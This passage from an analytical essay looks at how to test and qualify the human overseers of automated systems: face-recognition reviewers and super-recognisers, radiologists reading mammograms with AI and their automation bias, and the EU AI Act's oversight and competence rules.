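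Huegli and colleagues propose sending every flagged bag for a closer examination instead of letting the first screener decide about the alarm. The first screener would still search each image for weapons and for bombs that the machine had missed. At a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent, this policy would lead to about 70 unnecessary examinations for every 1,000 harmless bags. Newer computed tomography scanners, which build a three-dimensional image, could soon reduce that number to below 50.

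## People who check face-recognition matches

People who check face-recognition results often have only photographs to go on and may never find out whether they were right, whereas an airport screener who is unsure about an image can send the bag for a search.

Police forces and passport offices use face-recognition software that compares a photograph with every face in a database and returns a candidate list of the most similar ones. A facial reviewer then decides whether any of them shows the same person. As *Improving face identification with specialist teams* explains, the Australian Passport Office searches all its existing passport photographs when someone applies for a passport, where a match under another name suggests fraud.

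### Why look-alikes make the task hard

Comparing two photographs of strangers is harder than it sounds. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues found that even passport officers accepted 14 per cent of fraudulent ID photographs when comparing them with the people presenting them.

A candidate list is harder still to check, because the software has searched for look-alikes. Suppose one stranger in 10,000 resembles an applicant closely enough to fool a reviewer. A database of a million faces would then contain about 100 such people, and the software would tend to put them at the top of the list.

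In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists of this kind, using real Australian passport photographs. The software searched more than a million images and returned the eight most similar faces. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older passport photograph of the applicant, taken six to ten years earlier on average. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say the applicant was not there.

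In the first experiment, 36 students judged 300 lists each. They correctly judged 45 per cent of the lists for adult applicants, 41 per cent for adolescents and 39 per cent for children. In an older study with ten faces per list, people correctly judged about 70 per cent, partly because the photographs were taken only minutes apart and the faces had not aged. But White and colleagues' participants also did badly on lists that did not contain the applicant, which ageing cannot explain. The researchers attribute those errors to the look-alikes that the software had found.

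### Passport officers, students and examiners

The second experiment compared 24 facial reviewers from the Australian Passport Office, seven facial examiners, and 48 untrained students and members of the public. The reviewers had little training and checked candidate lists as one of many tasks. The examiners were specialists who make detailed comparisons in cases of suspected fraud. Everyone judged 180 lists, with 18 seconds for each.

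The reviewers were right 48.1 per cent of the time, the untrained group 47.6 per cent and the examiners 69.1 per cent. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 per cent.

Experience did not explain who did well. Individual passport officers scored from 20 to 85 per cent, with no significant link to years of employment. Among the reviewers, the correlation between experience and score was −0.25. The sample of 24 was small, but a positive correlation above about 0.2 is still unlikely. This may be partly because reviewers seldom find out when they have missed a fraud.

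The examiners did better mainly because they picked the wrong person less often. They were just as likely as everyone else to answer "not there" when the applicant was on the list. If they worked the same way on live applications, they would falsely match fewer innocent people but miss just as many fraudulent applications.

The size of the examiners' advantage is uncertain because only seven were tested. Its cause is also uncertain. The Passport Office did not formally select examiners at the time, but people who were good at the work may have been more likely to stay in it. The time limit may also have reduced their advantage, since eighteen seconds for eight faces leaves about two seconds per face, and examiners normally work slowly, comparing one feature after another.

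### What training courses add

Many organisations accept attendance at a training course as proof of competence. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed eleven such courses, nine of them from government agencies in Australia, Finland, the UK and the United States. All eleven taught facial anatomy and how to compare individual features, but only two mentioned how often people make mistakes.

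The researchers then tested four of the courses. Trainees judged pairs of faces before and after their course, and the researchers compared any improvement with that of a control group.

| Course | Trainees | Improvement compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses of one hour | 60 students | None on three tests |
| Half a day in person | 204 staff of an Australian government agency | None on three tests |
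| Three days in person | 32 British police officers and civilian staff | Small gains on two tests with good photographs, none on casework images |

After the half-day course, 93 per cent of trainees believed they had improved. Employers should therefore not rely on reviewers' own opinion of whether they are ready.

The casework test is the most relevant to qualification because it was the closest to the job. It paired clear photographs, such as mugshots, with poorer images, such as stills from security cameras. After three days of training, the police trainees were right 72 per cent of the time, and the untrained controls were right 71 per cent of the time. The poorer images may not have shown the details the trainees had learned to compare, but police often have no better ones.

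Longer training may still work. Examiners train for much longer, with mentoring and feedback from senior colleagues, and Towler and colleagues did not test that kind of programme. They cite an experiment in which weaker performers improved after working with stronger ones, which is a reason to pair new reviewers with proven ones during probation. But most reviewers get no comparable training, and their courses typically last between one hour and five days, according to *When experience does not promote expertise*.

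### Selecting people who are good with faces

Some police forces instead look for super-recognisers, people who score far above average on tests of face recognition. Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting police super-recognisers*, describe how the New South Wales Police Force did this. About 1,600 employees completed three online tests of matching and remembering faces. Fifty-four averaged more than 1.7 standard deviations above the published norm, and 15 of them exceeded that mark on every test. Thirty-eight of the 54, including 11 of the 15, then came to a laboratory for further testing.

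On White and colleagues' candidate-list task, one of the laboratory tests, the 38 people selected through a few online tests were right 65.4 per cent of the time, and the 11 who had met the stricter standard were right 73.4 per cent of the time. Neither figure differed significantly from the trained examiners' 69.1 per cent, so both groups did about as well as the specialists.

Nobody has compared selection and training directly on the same staff, but the evidence for selection is much stronger than the evidence for short training courses. Selection suits large organisations best, because fewer than one in 100 of the employees tested met the stricter standard. Organisations could also combine the two. Dunn and colleagues note that fingerprint examiners improve with training, and that those who start with more natural ability are more accurate later.

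High scores on one face test carried over only partly to others. On the follow-up tests, 12 of the 38 people fell below the 1.7 mark for both matching and memory, and only 10 passed it for both. Some decline is normal in any group chosen for extreme scores, because a few members got those scores by luck. All but two of the 38 still scored above the student average. *Individuals who are 'super recognisers' show superior performance on independent measures* (2025) also reports that super-recognisers did better on separate tests of face perception, memory and matching.

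Although the officers were talented at recognising faces, they were no better than students at remembering the scene in which they had seen a face. This matters in police work because an officer who recognises a man on a recording may be no better than anyone else at recalling whether she knows him from an old case or from the local café.

The Berlin Police has a test, called beSure, that is closer to the job. It uses real police images, and its wrong answers are faces that an algorithm had mistaken for the right person. *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (Ramon and Vowels, 2026) compared beSure with three laboratory tests. BeSure is a sensible way to choose overseers, because it favours people who do not make the same mistakes as the software.

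Of the 270 officers who completed every test, 68 qualified as super-recognisers on the laboratory tests. As a group, they did better than the other officers on all five parts of beSure. If scores follow a bell curve, the reported differences mean a randomly chosen super-recogniser would beat a randomly chosen other officer 62 per cent of the time on the first part and 83 per cent on the last and hardest. But some officers who had not qualified did very well on the police material, so a force that relied on laboratory tests alone would turn away some of its best reviewers. The 270 were volunteers from a force of nearly 18,000. Ramon helped to develop beSure and advises the Berlin Police.

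Neither the Australian nor the German study measured how the selected officers performed at work, so it is still unknown how well the tests predict performance on live casework.

### When reviewers see the software's answer

At a border or a bank, the software often compares just two photographs and reports whether they show the same person. The overseer can accept or overrule the software's answer, so automation bias is a risk here too.

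Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 members of the American public to judge 78 pairs of faces. Participants first decided alone, then saw a simulated system's answer and could change their minds. The researchers had told them that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Seeing its answers raised participants' accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, but they would have scored 92.3 per cent by always accepting its answers.

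When the software was right, participants switched to its answer in 1,513 of 9,288 trials, or 16 per cent. When it was wrong, they abandoned a correct answer in 138 of 774 trials, or 18 per cent. The similar rates suggest that they could hardly tell good advice from bad. They switched far more often when their first answer was a guess than when they felt sure of it.

People's beliefs about the software's accuracy also affect how they use it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, told 94 participants that an AI system was 95 per cent accurate in one block of trials and 70 per cent accurate in another. In fact, the same system produced all the answers, and its true accuracy was about 93 per cent. For the block labelled 95 per cent, a typical participant in the published model had a 95 per cent chance of being right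 when the software was right and about a 73 per cent chance when it was wrong. With the 70 per cent label, the chance of being right when the software was wrong rose to about 79 per cent.

Part of the gap between 95 and 73 per cent may not come from the advice, because the pairs that fooled the software may also have been hard for people. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite evidence that people and software tend to make mistakes on the same pairs. This is a serious problem for oversight, because reviewers are then least able to help on the pairs the software gets wrong.

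In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, no participant was as accurate as the software, which was right about all 160 pairs. Participants knew that it had been more than 99.9 per cent accurate on similar tests.

How much a reviewer adds depends on how often she overrules correct answers. Suppose she corrects half of the software's mistakes. If the software is right 92.3 per cent of the time, she improves on it only if she overrules fewer than about 4 per cent of its correct answers. If it is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the limit falls to one in 2,000. A reviewer who was useful with an old system could therefore reduce the accuracy of a better one, which is another reason to requalify reviewers when the software changes.

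A colleague's verdict can influence a reviewer as much as a computer's. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, a study of 376 volunteers, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) found that an earlier verdict shifted judgements whether the volunteers thought it came from a computer or a person. The two-person check in the EU's AI Act is therefore more useful if the second reviewer cannot see the first one's verdict.

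Good experiences with a system can also make people less careful. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, studied on-screen labels that supposedly gave a computer's answer. According to Kokje and colleagues' summary, the labels influenced participants even when they were told to ignore them. After a round with feedback in which every label was correct, participants relied on the labels more and made more errors when some were wrong.

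### Time pressure, case information and rare matches

Laboratory tests can be criticised for leaving out much of what makes live work difficult, such as a queue of travellers or a detective who already suspects someone. Hua and colleagues did study time pressure, by showing each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. With less time, participants were less accurate on their own and changed their answers more often after seeing the software's answer. They did not accept significantly more of the software's errors, but it made only two in each condition, too few to tell whether time pressure makes people accept more of them.

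Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested whether case information affects which face people identify as a match. They showed 149 members of the public a surveillance image of a robber and three similar-looking men, all presumably innocent. They randomly assigned each man a description: one had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time and one had served in the military. Of the 84 participants who identified someone, 51 per cent chose the man said to have committed similar crimes, 26 per cent chose the one said to have been in prison and 23 per cent chose the one said to have served in the military.

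In a second task, the researchers gave the men random confidence scores instead. Participants rated the man with the highest score as most similar to the robber, but they did not identify him more often than the others. The participants were not professionals, each task used only one set of faces, and most did poorly on the attention check, so the exact percentages are unlikely to hold elsewhere.

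A police force could hide criminal records and confidence scores until the reviewer has written down her decision. It could also put misleading records into a qualification test and see whether candidates' answers change. Super-recognisers should take this test too. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* warns that pressure to solve cases, or knowledge of a colleague's verdict, may also influence them.

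Real matches are also rarer in live work than in the laboratory. White and colleagues put the applicant in half of their lists, but cite an estimate that only one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. If a reviewer picked a wrong face in even 20 per cent of the lists that contained no match, she would accuse about 80 honest applicants for every fraudulent one. A passport office could hardly work with so many false accusations, so reviewers probably miss more frauds in live work, as the low-prevalence effect would predict. In an experiment that Mueller and colleagues describe, participants missed about a quarter of mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly half when only one pair in ten was.

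### What police and passport bodies require

In 2015 the Australian Passport Office had no formal selection process for either reviewers or examiners. According to Dunn and colleagues, it has since used face tests to choose specialists. The Berlin Police went further and based its test on its own images and several kinds of police work. Officers it selected have worked at the European Football Championship and on investigations into the city's New Year's riots.

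Requirements in the United States have been looser. Stewart and Kukucka report that many agencies do not require training for people who use face recognition. They cite a 2023 GAO audit, which found that only 5 per cent of FBI agents who used the technology had completed formal training. Across seven federal agencies, untrained users had run nearly 60,000 searches. Practice may have improved since the audit.

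Stewart and Kukucka also say that face recognition has contributed to wrongful arrests, but they do not describe the training or test results of the people who reviewed those matches, so we can't tell whether better-qualified reviewers would have prevented the arrests. An investigator would also need the candidate list and a record of what the reviewer knew about the case, because even a skilled reviewer can make a mistake if she has already heard that one candidate is a convicted robber.

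Planted test cases could measure how well reviewers perform before anyone is arrested. White and colleagues suggest adding known matches to live candidate lists. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding people who cannot be guilty, such as someone who died before the crime. A reviewer who picks one of these people has definitely made an error, but it harms no one.

Planting known matches would also produce results much faster than waiting for real frauds. The officers in White and colleagues' study checked about 60 lists a day, so at a rate of one fraud in 400 applications, a reviewer would see a real one about every seven working days. If her employer planted one match a day, it would take about six weeks to collect the 29 results needed to certify a 90 per cent catch rate.

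Perhaps very few reviewers would reach that standard, since the best passport officer in the study was right only 85 per cent of the time. The employer could set a lower pass mark, have several people judge each difficult list separately, and combine their judgements. Towler and colleagues recommend this because research has found that it makes identification substantially more accurate.

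## Doctors who read scans with AI

Two people read every screening mammogram in England and the Australian state of New South Wales, so breast screening there already combines two people's judgements, as Towler and colleagues recommend for face matching. Hospitals can also find out who was right, which passport offices often cannot do, so researchers can check directly whether doctors who do well on a test also do well in the clinic.

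### What a test set measures

A test set is a collection of old mammograms whose outcomes the examiners know. The candidate decides whether to recall each woman for further examination. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the candidate recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the candidate does not recall. If a set includes 15 women with cancer and 94 without, a radiologist who recalls 12 of those with cancer and 23 of those without has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 76 per cent.

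Test sets contain a much higher proportion of cancers than ordinary work does, because otherwise they would have to be enormous. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, report about seven cancers per 1,000 women screened. At that rate a doctor has to read almost 2,900 mammograms to see 20 cancers, whereas a test set can include 20 among 60 mammograms. Every candidate also reads the same images, while in the clinic one doctor may get harder cases than another.

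Candidates may do better on a test than at work. They know that they are being tested, that cancers will be common and that no patient depends on their answers. One reason to expect a difference is that radiologists in Evans and colleagues' experiment with hidden mammograms missed more cancers when cancers were rare.

### Why the early comparisons disagree

Rutter and Taplin (2000) compared 27 American radiologists' scores on a test of 113 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer, with their results in the clinic. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) report in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* that, in this study, specificity on the test correlated at 0.41 with specificity in the clinic, but there was no evidence of a link for sensitivity. They print the sensitivity correlation as −0.18, although the interval beside it, from −0.27 to 0.59,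 fits +0.18 much better. With either sign, the study did not clearly show that radiologists who found more cancers on the test also found more in the clinic.

The correlation for specificity is less encouraging than it looks, because a radiologist who is reluctant to recall patients will have high specificity both on the test and in practice, whether or not she is good at telling cancer from healthy tissue. In signal detection theory's terms, the test may have measured her criterion (her threshold for recalling a patient) and revealed little about her *d′* (her ability to tell the two apart).

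Gur and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already judged in the clinic, mixed with new ones. On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and they differed less from one another. One possible reason, as Soh and colleagues point out, is that they had computer-aided detection in the clinic but not in the laboratory. The laboratory test therefore didn't measure how well they read mammograms with the aid they used at work.

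Soh and colleagues tried to remove such differences. They gave each of ten expert readers up to 200 mammograms that the reader had judged before, with the same information as in the clinic, and compared the new decisions with the old ones. Agreement, measured by Kendall's *W*, was 0.72 when readers worked at their usual clinic and 0.73 in a laboratory that imitated one. It fell to 0.69 when readers could not see the woman's earlier mammograms.

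Soh and colleagues call this agreement reasonable. For two readings, *W* is roughly (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between them, so two unrelated readings would score about 0.5. A *W* of 0.73 therefore corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.46. But five other experts who read one set twice under identical conditions reached only 0.77, or a correlation of about 0.54. Most of the disagreement between test and clinic may come from people being inconsistent when they look at the same difficult image twice.

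Readers in this study also tended to find more cancers on the test than they had in the clinic, the opposite of what Gur and colleagues found. The difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant, and the choice of cases could have produced it. Soh and colleagues tried to include in each reader's test ten cancers the reader had caught in the clinic and ten the reader had missed, which fixed clinical sensitivity at about 50 per cent. If some of the misses were lapses of attention, the reader would catch those cancers on the test. On one reader's set, the five other experts found a median of 70 per cent of the cancers.

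The studies reached different conclusions partly because they measured different things. If every radiologist caught 10 percentage points fewer cancers on a test than in the clinic, the laboratory effect would be large, but the best radiologists on the test would still be the best in the clinic, so an employer could rely on the ranking. The group's average could also be identical in both places while individuals swapped ranks, which would make the test useless for choosing people. Qualification depends on the ranking, and only Rutter and Taplin examined it.

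### Do better scorers find more cancers?

Miglioretti and colleagues repeated the comparison between test and clinical performance with 83 American radiologists. Each read one of four test sets, and 48 of them read a fifth set two years later. Across all the sets, the correlation between test and clinical performance was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, and neither differed significantly from zero.

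The results were better for the two sets that had only 15 cancers, many of them hard to see. An expert panel had decided which women radiologists should recall, including some who did not have cancer. On these two sets, the share of those women whom a radiologist recalled correlated at 0.46 with her sensitivity in the clinic. Miglioretti and colleagues conclude that a test reflects clinical work better when it has fewer and more difficult cancers. This is plausible because easy cancers cannot separate good readers from average ones, and a lower cancer rate is closer to normal work.

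The 0.46 correlation is far from certain, however. Most of the 30 correlations for individual sets came from fewer than 25 radiologists, and one or two would look significant by chance alone. For a set with 30 cancers, one of the correlations was −0.60, with an interval that excluded zero. Chance probably explains why radiologists who did better on that test appeared to do worse with patients, and it could have inflated the 0.46 as well.

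The clinical record is also a poor measure of any one person. The 58 radiologists with enough cancers for a comparison with the first four sets had read an average of 26 each in three years. A radiologist whose true sensitivity is 87 per cent could easily find anywhere from 74 to 100 per cent of 26 cancers. If radiologists' true sensitivities have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, chance causes more than half of the variation in their clinical scores, and even a flawless test would correlate with those scores at only about 0.67. Studying only practising readers may lower the correlations further by narrowing the range of skill.

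A smaller Australian study gave a more favourable result. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Certain performance values arising from mammographic test set readings correlate well*, compared 20 radiologists' results on a test of 60 mammograms with two years of their clinical records. The radiologists had to mark where the cancer was, so they got no credit for recalling the right woman for the wrong reason. Their sensitivity on the test correlated at 0.57 with their sensitivity in the clinic, though with only 20 people the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Specificity on the test did not correlate significantly with any clinical measure, the reverse of the pattern in Rutter and Taplin's study.

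### The British PERFORMS scheme

Britain has the longest experience of testing working readers, through a scheme called PERFORMS that has run since about 1991. Readers in the national screening programme read sets of 60 difficult mammograms, then compare their answers with the pathology results and the opinion of an expert panel. Those who score far below their colleagues may have their practice reviewed or get further training. PERFORMS is a form of requalification, but a low score does not automatically remove a reader from the programme.

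Scott, Evans and colleagues (2009), in *The relationship between real life breast screening and an annual self assessment*, describe earlier evidence as equivocal on whether PERFORMS reflects live work. They compared the two for about 40 readers in one region and found a positive link. Chen, James and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography*, had data on 536 readers, enough to measure the link much more precisely. They counted the cancers that each person missed as first reader and a second reader caught, and compared this count with the cancers the person missed in PERFORMS over three years.

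| Comparison | Readers | Clinical measure | Correlation with test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutter and Taplin | 27 | Sensitivity and specificity | 0.41 for specificity, no clear link for sensitivity |
| Scott and colleagues | About 40 | Several measures from one year | 0.29 to 0.41 where significant |
| Soh and colleagues, 2015 | 20 | Two years of clinical records | 0.57 for sensitivity, no clear link for test specificity |
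| Miglioretti and colleagues | 83 | Sensitivity and specificity over one to three years | 0.15 and 0.14 across all sets |
| Chen and colleagues | 536 | Cancers that only the second reader caught | 0.23 |

PERFORMS scores are almost certainly linked to performance in the clinic, but the correlation is only 0.23, so a reader in the top half on PERFORMS has a 57 per cent chance of being in the top half in the clinic. That is too weak to support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the scheme accurately reflects performance in real life. Their clinical measure also leaves out any cancer that both readers missed.

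PERFORMS may be better at identifying weak readers than at ranking everyone. Between 2013 and 2016, 56 readers who had at least one very low score found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, while 396 others found 7.9. For a reader who sees 5,000 women a year, that is a difference of three or four cancers. But the groups overlapped a great deal, so a very low score is a good reason to review a reader's work but not to dismiss them. If results in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen low scorer would find fewer cancers than a randomly chosen one of the others 63 per cent of the time.

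### When the AI is wrong

These comparisons measure how well people read mammograms. A doctor who reads with AI also has to notice when the system is wrong, which a good reader of mammograms may do poorly.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested for this bias in radiologists at three levels of experience. Accuracy fell when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and much further among inexperienced radiologists than among very experienced ones. The two groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, so a test using only correct suggestions would hardly have distinguished them.

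Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the researchers did not compare these results with how the radiologists performed without AI. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard to rate anyway, so automation bias may not have caused the whole fall in accuracy. A wrong rating also does not always mean a missed cancer. Radiologists rated the images on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, and a woman may need a biopsy whether her mammogram is rated "suspicious" or "highly suggestive of malignancy".

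In another experiment, readers missed more cancers when the AI wrongly suggested that there was none. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that their median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent, and that they looked at these cancers less often and for a shorter time. If the AI's answer stops readers from looking, telling them to trust their own judgement will help much less than it might if they examined the cancer and then deferred to the AI.

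Dratsch suggested several remedies to RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, whose journal published his experiment. Developers could show how likely each suggestion is to be correct, and hospitals could teach doctors how the system reaches its answers. Doctors might also defer to the system less if they feel accountable for their decisions. These are reasonable ideas for training, but the experiment did not test them. His team also planned to use eye-tracking to study radiologists' decisions (RSNA, 2023).

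Evaluations of any such training have to test how radiologists respond to the AI's correct suggestions as well as its wrong ones. Suppose an AI system marks 90 per cent of cancers. A radiologist using it finds 95 per cent of the cancers it marks and 20 per cent of those it misses, or 87.5 per cent overall. After a course makes her more sceptical of the AI, she finds 50 per cent of the cancers it misses but only 90 per cent of those it marks, so her total falls to 86 per cent.

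### A test that includes the machine's mistakes

A test taken without AI cannot measure how well someone resists the AI's errors, because two people with the same score may respond differently to a wrong suggestion. The table uses the same imaginary AI system.

| Share of cancers found | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 80% | 80% |
| When the AI marks the cancer | 95% | 95% |
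| When the AI misses the cancer | 70% | 20% |
| Overall with AI | 92.5% | 87.5% |

Both radiologists get the same score on the unaided test. Adding the AI with its usual error rate makes the test only a little more useful, since the AI would miss about two cancers in a set of 20. Radiologist B's clinical results would not look alarming either, because she finds more cancers with the AI than she did alone.

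A hospital would also wait a long time for the AI to make enough real errors. If seven in every 1,000 women screened have cancer and the AI misses one cancer in ten, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year will encounter three or four of these missed cancers. It would take her more than eight years to see the 29 needed to certify a catch rate of 90 per cent.

Examiners therefore have to add extra AI errors, just as they already add extra cancers. If a test included 20 cancers that the AI had missed and the pass mark was 10, radiologist A would pass 98 per cent of the time and radiologist B less than 1 per cent. The examiners could take these cases from the system's real mistakes, which may look different from errors invented for a test. They would also need healthy mammograms that the AI wrongly flags, so that nobody can pass by recalling every woman.

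The comparison is fairest if each mammogram appears with a correct suggestion for some candidates and a wrong one for others, because any difference in results then comes from the suggestion rather than the difficulty of the image. Starting with a run of correct suggestions, as Dratsch and colleagues did, is also worthwhile, because a candidate who sees the AI fail on the first few images will be on her guard for the rest of the test.

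If the AI were wrong on only one mammogram in ten, a set with 20 cancers it had missed would need at least 200 mammograms. A hospital could instead hide one of these missed cancers a week among a radiologist's live work and have 20 results in less than five months. Evans and colleagues have shown that a hospital can hide old mammograms in its workload. The hospital would have to attach the AI's original answer to each planted case and make sure that nobody contacted the patient again.

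### When doctors stop reading without AI

Passing such a test once may not be enough if working with AI weakens the skill a doctor needs to correct it. According to the World Economic Forum's article, experts are likely to lose skill wherever they only check a system's work. The article's example is a lawyer who may become worse at noticing what a draft has left out after two years of reviewing contracts drafted by AI.

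In 2025 researchers reported that endoscopists, who examine the inside of the body with a camera, detected less when working without AI after it had been introduced than before. They may have lost skill, but the fall could also have come from different patients, a heavier workload or a change in which examinations doctors carry out without AI. Hospitals that introduce AI in breast screening could separate these explanations by starting at different, randomly chosen times and testing all their scan readers without AI throughout. If skill fell only where AI was already in use, workload and other changes common to all the hospitals would be an unlikely cause.

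A fall in one person's skill is hard to detect. Suppose a radiologist's sensitivity drops from 80 to 70 per cent after she starts using AI. An examiner would need her results on about 290 cancers from before the change and another 290 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop at the usual significance level. Ten radiologists could supply these results with 29 cancers each in each period, or somewhat more because one person's answers tend to be similar. A hospital can therefore detect a loss of skill across its staff as a group long before it can tell which radiologists are losing skill.

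Requalification in a hospital that uses AI needs to test doctors both with and without it. Testing them without the AI shows whether they could still work if the system broke down and whether they still know enough to contradict it. Testing them with the AI shows whether they do contradict it, since a radiologist could keep all of her skill and still accept every suggestion.

### Introducing AI under supervision

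Existing requirements for readers mostly cover volume and reading skill. In England, a reader must interpret at least 5,000 mammograms a year, including 1,500 as first reader. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in missed cancers between readers who exceeded 1,500 first reads and those who did not, but the result was close to significance, so a small difference may exist. Miglioretti and colleagues say test sets could help radiologists in the United States meet the self-assessment part of the American Board of Radiology's requirements for keeping their certification.

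Checks are much less common in some other places. Michalopoulou reports on 110 readers from six countries who took a PERFORMS test set. On average they detected 74 per cent of the cancers, but individual results ran from 0 to 100 per cent. Only about half of those who answered a questionnaire said their workplace had any quality assurance. A hospital that gives AI to such a group without first testing the readers will not know which of them could correct the system.

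A hospital would learn more from a period of probation with the AI than from a certificate of attendance. For the first few weeks, each radiologist could record her decision before seeing the AI's suggestion and again afterward. A supervisor could count how often she abandoned a correct decision and how often the AI led her to correct a wrong one, then update the counts when the hospital discovers cancers later. Deciding first may protect her from automation bias, so her results could be worse once she sees the suggestion from the start. The hospital should therefore repeat the count with planted cases after she stops deciding first.

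A second reader is also a useful check on the first. Chen and colleagues could count missed cancers only because another person had read the same mammograms. If a hospital let AI replace the second reader, it would no longer discover the cancers that the AI and the remaining radiologist both missed until the women fell ill or came back for screening. It could keep a second human reader for a random tenth of the mammograms. In a programme that screens 50,000 women a year, that tenth would include about 35 cancers. If the radiologist and the AI together missed one in ten, the second reader could find three or four misses a year, enough to reveal a serious problem in the programme but far too few to judge any one radiologist.

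## What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will give hospitals a general duty to put competent people in charge of high-risk medical AI from August 2028. The Act also covers employers, banks, schools and police forces, and its high-risk category includes systems that sift job applications, assess borrowers or identify people by their faces. Outside a few closely regulated jobs such as airport screening, employers have mostly decided for themselves how good an overseer has to be, and the Act may change this less than its wording suggests.

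### What providers and deployers have to do

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, shows no changes to Articles 14 and 26, the two main articles on oversight.

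Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (Article 26(2)).

| What an overseer needs | The provider's duty | The deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Describe its accuracy, limits and known risks in the instructions | Choose competent, trained people |
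| Power to intervene | Make it possible to override an output and stop the system safely | Give the overseer the authority to do so |
| Protection against automation bias | Enable her to remain aware of it | No separate duty |
| Good working conditions | Identify measures for the deployer to take | Give her the necessary support |

Suppose a recruiter does not know that a hiring system often misreads foreign degrees. The provider may be at fault for leaving this weakness out of the instructions, or the employer may be at fault for not training her on it. The provider's duties under Article 14 apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so they vary from system to system.

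Articles 4, 14 and 26 do not require an exam, pass mark or probation. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so each deployer decides what competence is necessary, though a regulator or court may disagree. Other EU rules, such as those for certifying airport screeners, are much more specific.

The Act also sets more exact requirements for AI systems than for the people who oversee them. Providers must test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. An employer will therefore know how accurate its hiring system was in tests, but it has no explicit duty to measure the accuracy of the recruiter who corrects the system's output.

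### When the duties begin

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometrics, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another delay if technical standards are late.

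If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use before the Act's requirements for it take effect, the Act generally covers it only once its design changes significantly. A private employer that installs a hiring system in November 2027 might therefore use it for years without having to meet Article 26(2), depending on whether the provider's updates count as significant changes. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes.

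Some overseers fall outside these duties. The Act does not generally apply to development before a system reaches the market, so Article 26(2) does not require the annotators who rate a model's answers during training to be qualified. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime. The Commission must write new machinery rules that reflect Article 14, but they do not have to reflect Article 26. A factory robot may therefore need a stop function without its owner having an equivalent duty under the AI Act to choose a competent person to use it.

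A related duty in Article 4 has applied since February 2, 2025. Providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not, must work on their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills to use AI in an informed way. They originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of literacy. Since the Omnibus, they only have to support its development and need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. Lawmakers explained that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

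Under the old wording of Article 4, a test was an obvious way for an employer to check whether its staff had reached a sufficient level. A suitable course may be enough under the new wording, even if some people learn little from it. This looser standard does not replace the competence requirement in Article 26(2), but Article 4 is the only one of the two in force until December 2027 at the earliest.

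### Two people for each biometric match

The Act's most specific staffing rule concerns remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A passport gate that compares a traveller's face with her passport photograph performs biometric verification, which the Act defines separately.

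If two reviewers each wrongly confirm 20 per cent of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4 per cent. But a close look-alike may fool both of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will confirm 12 per cent. The rule also blocks more correct matches, because these need two confirmations as well. If each reviewer confirms 80 per cent of correct matches, two independent reviewers will both confirm only 64 per cent.

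The word "separately" in Article 14(5) suggests that the second reviewer must do more than sign off on a colleague's decision. But the article does not specify whether the second reviewer may know the first one's decision. It also sets no test of competence. A job title is poor evidence of competence, since Australian passport reviewers did no better than untrained people at checking candidate lists.

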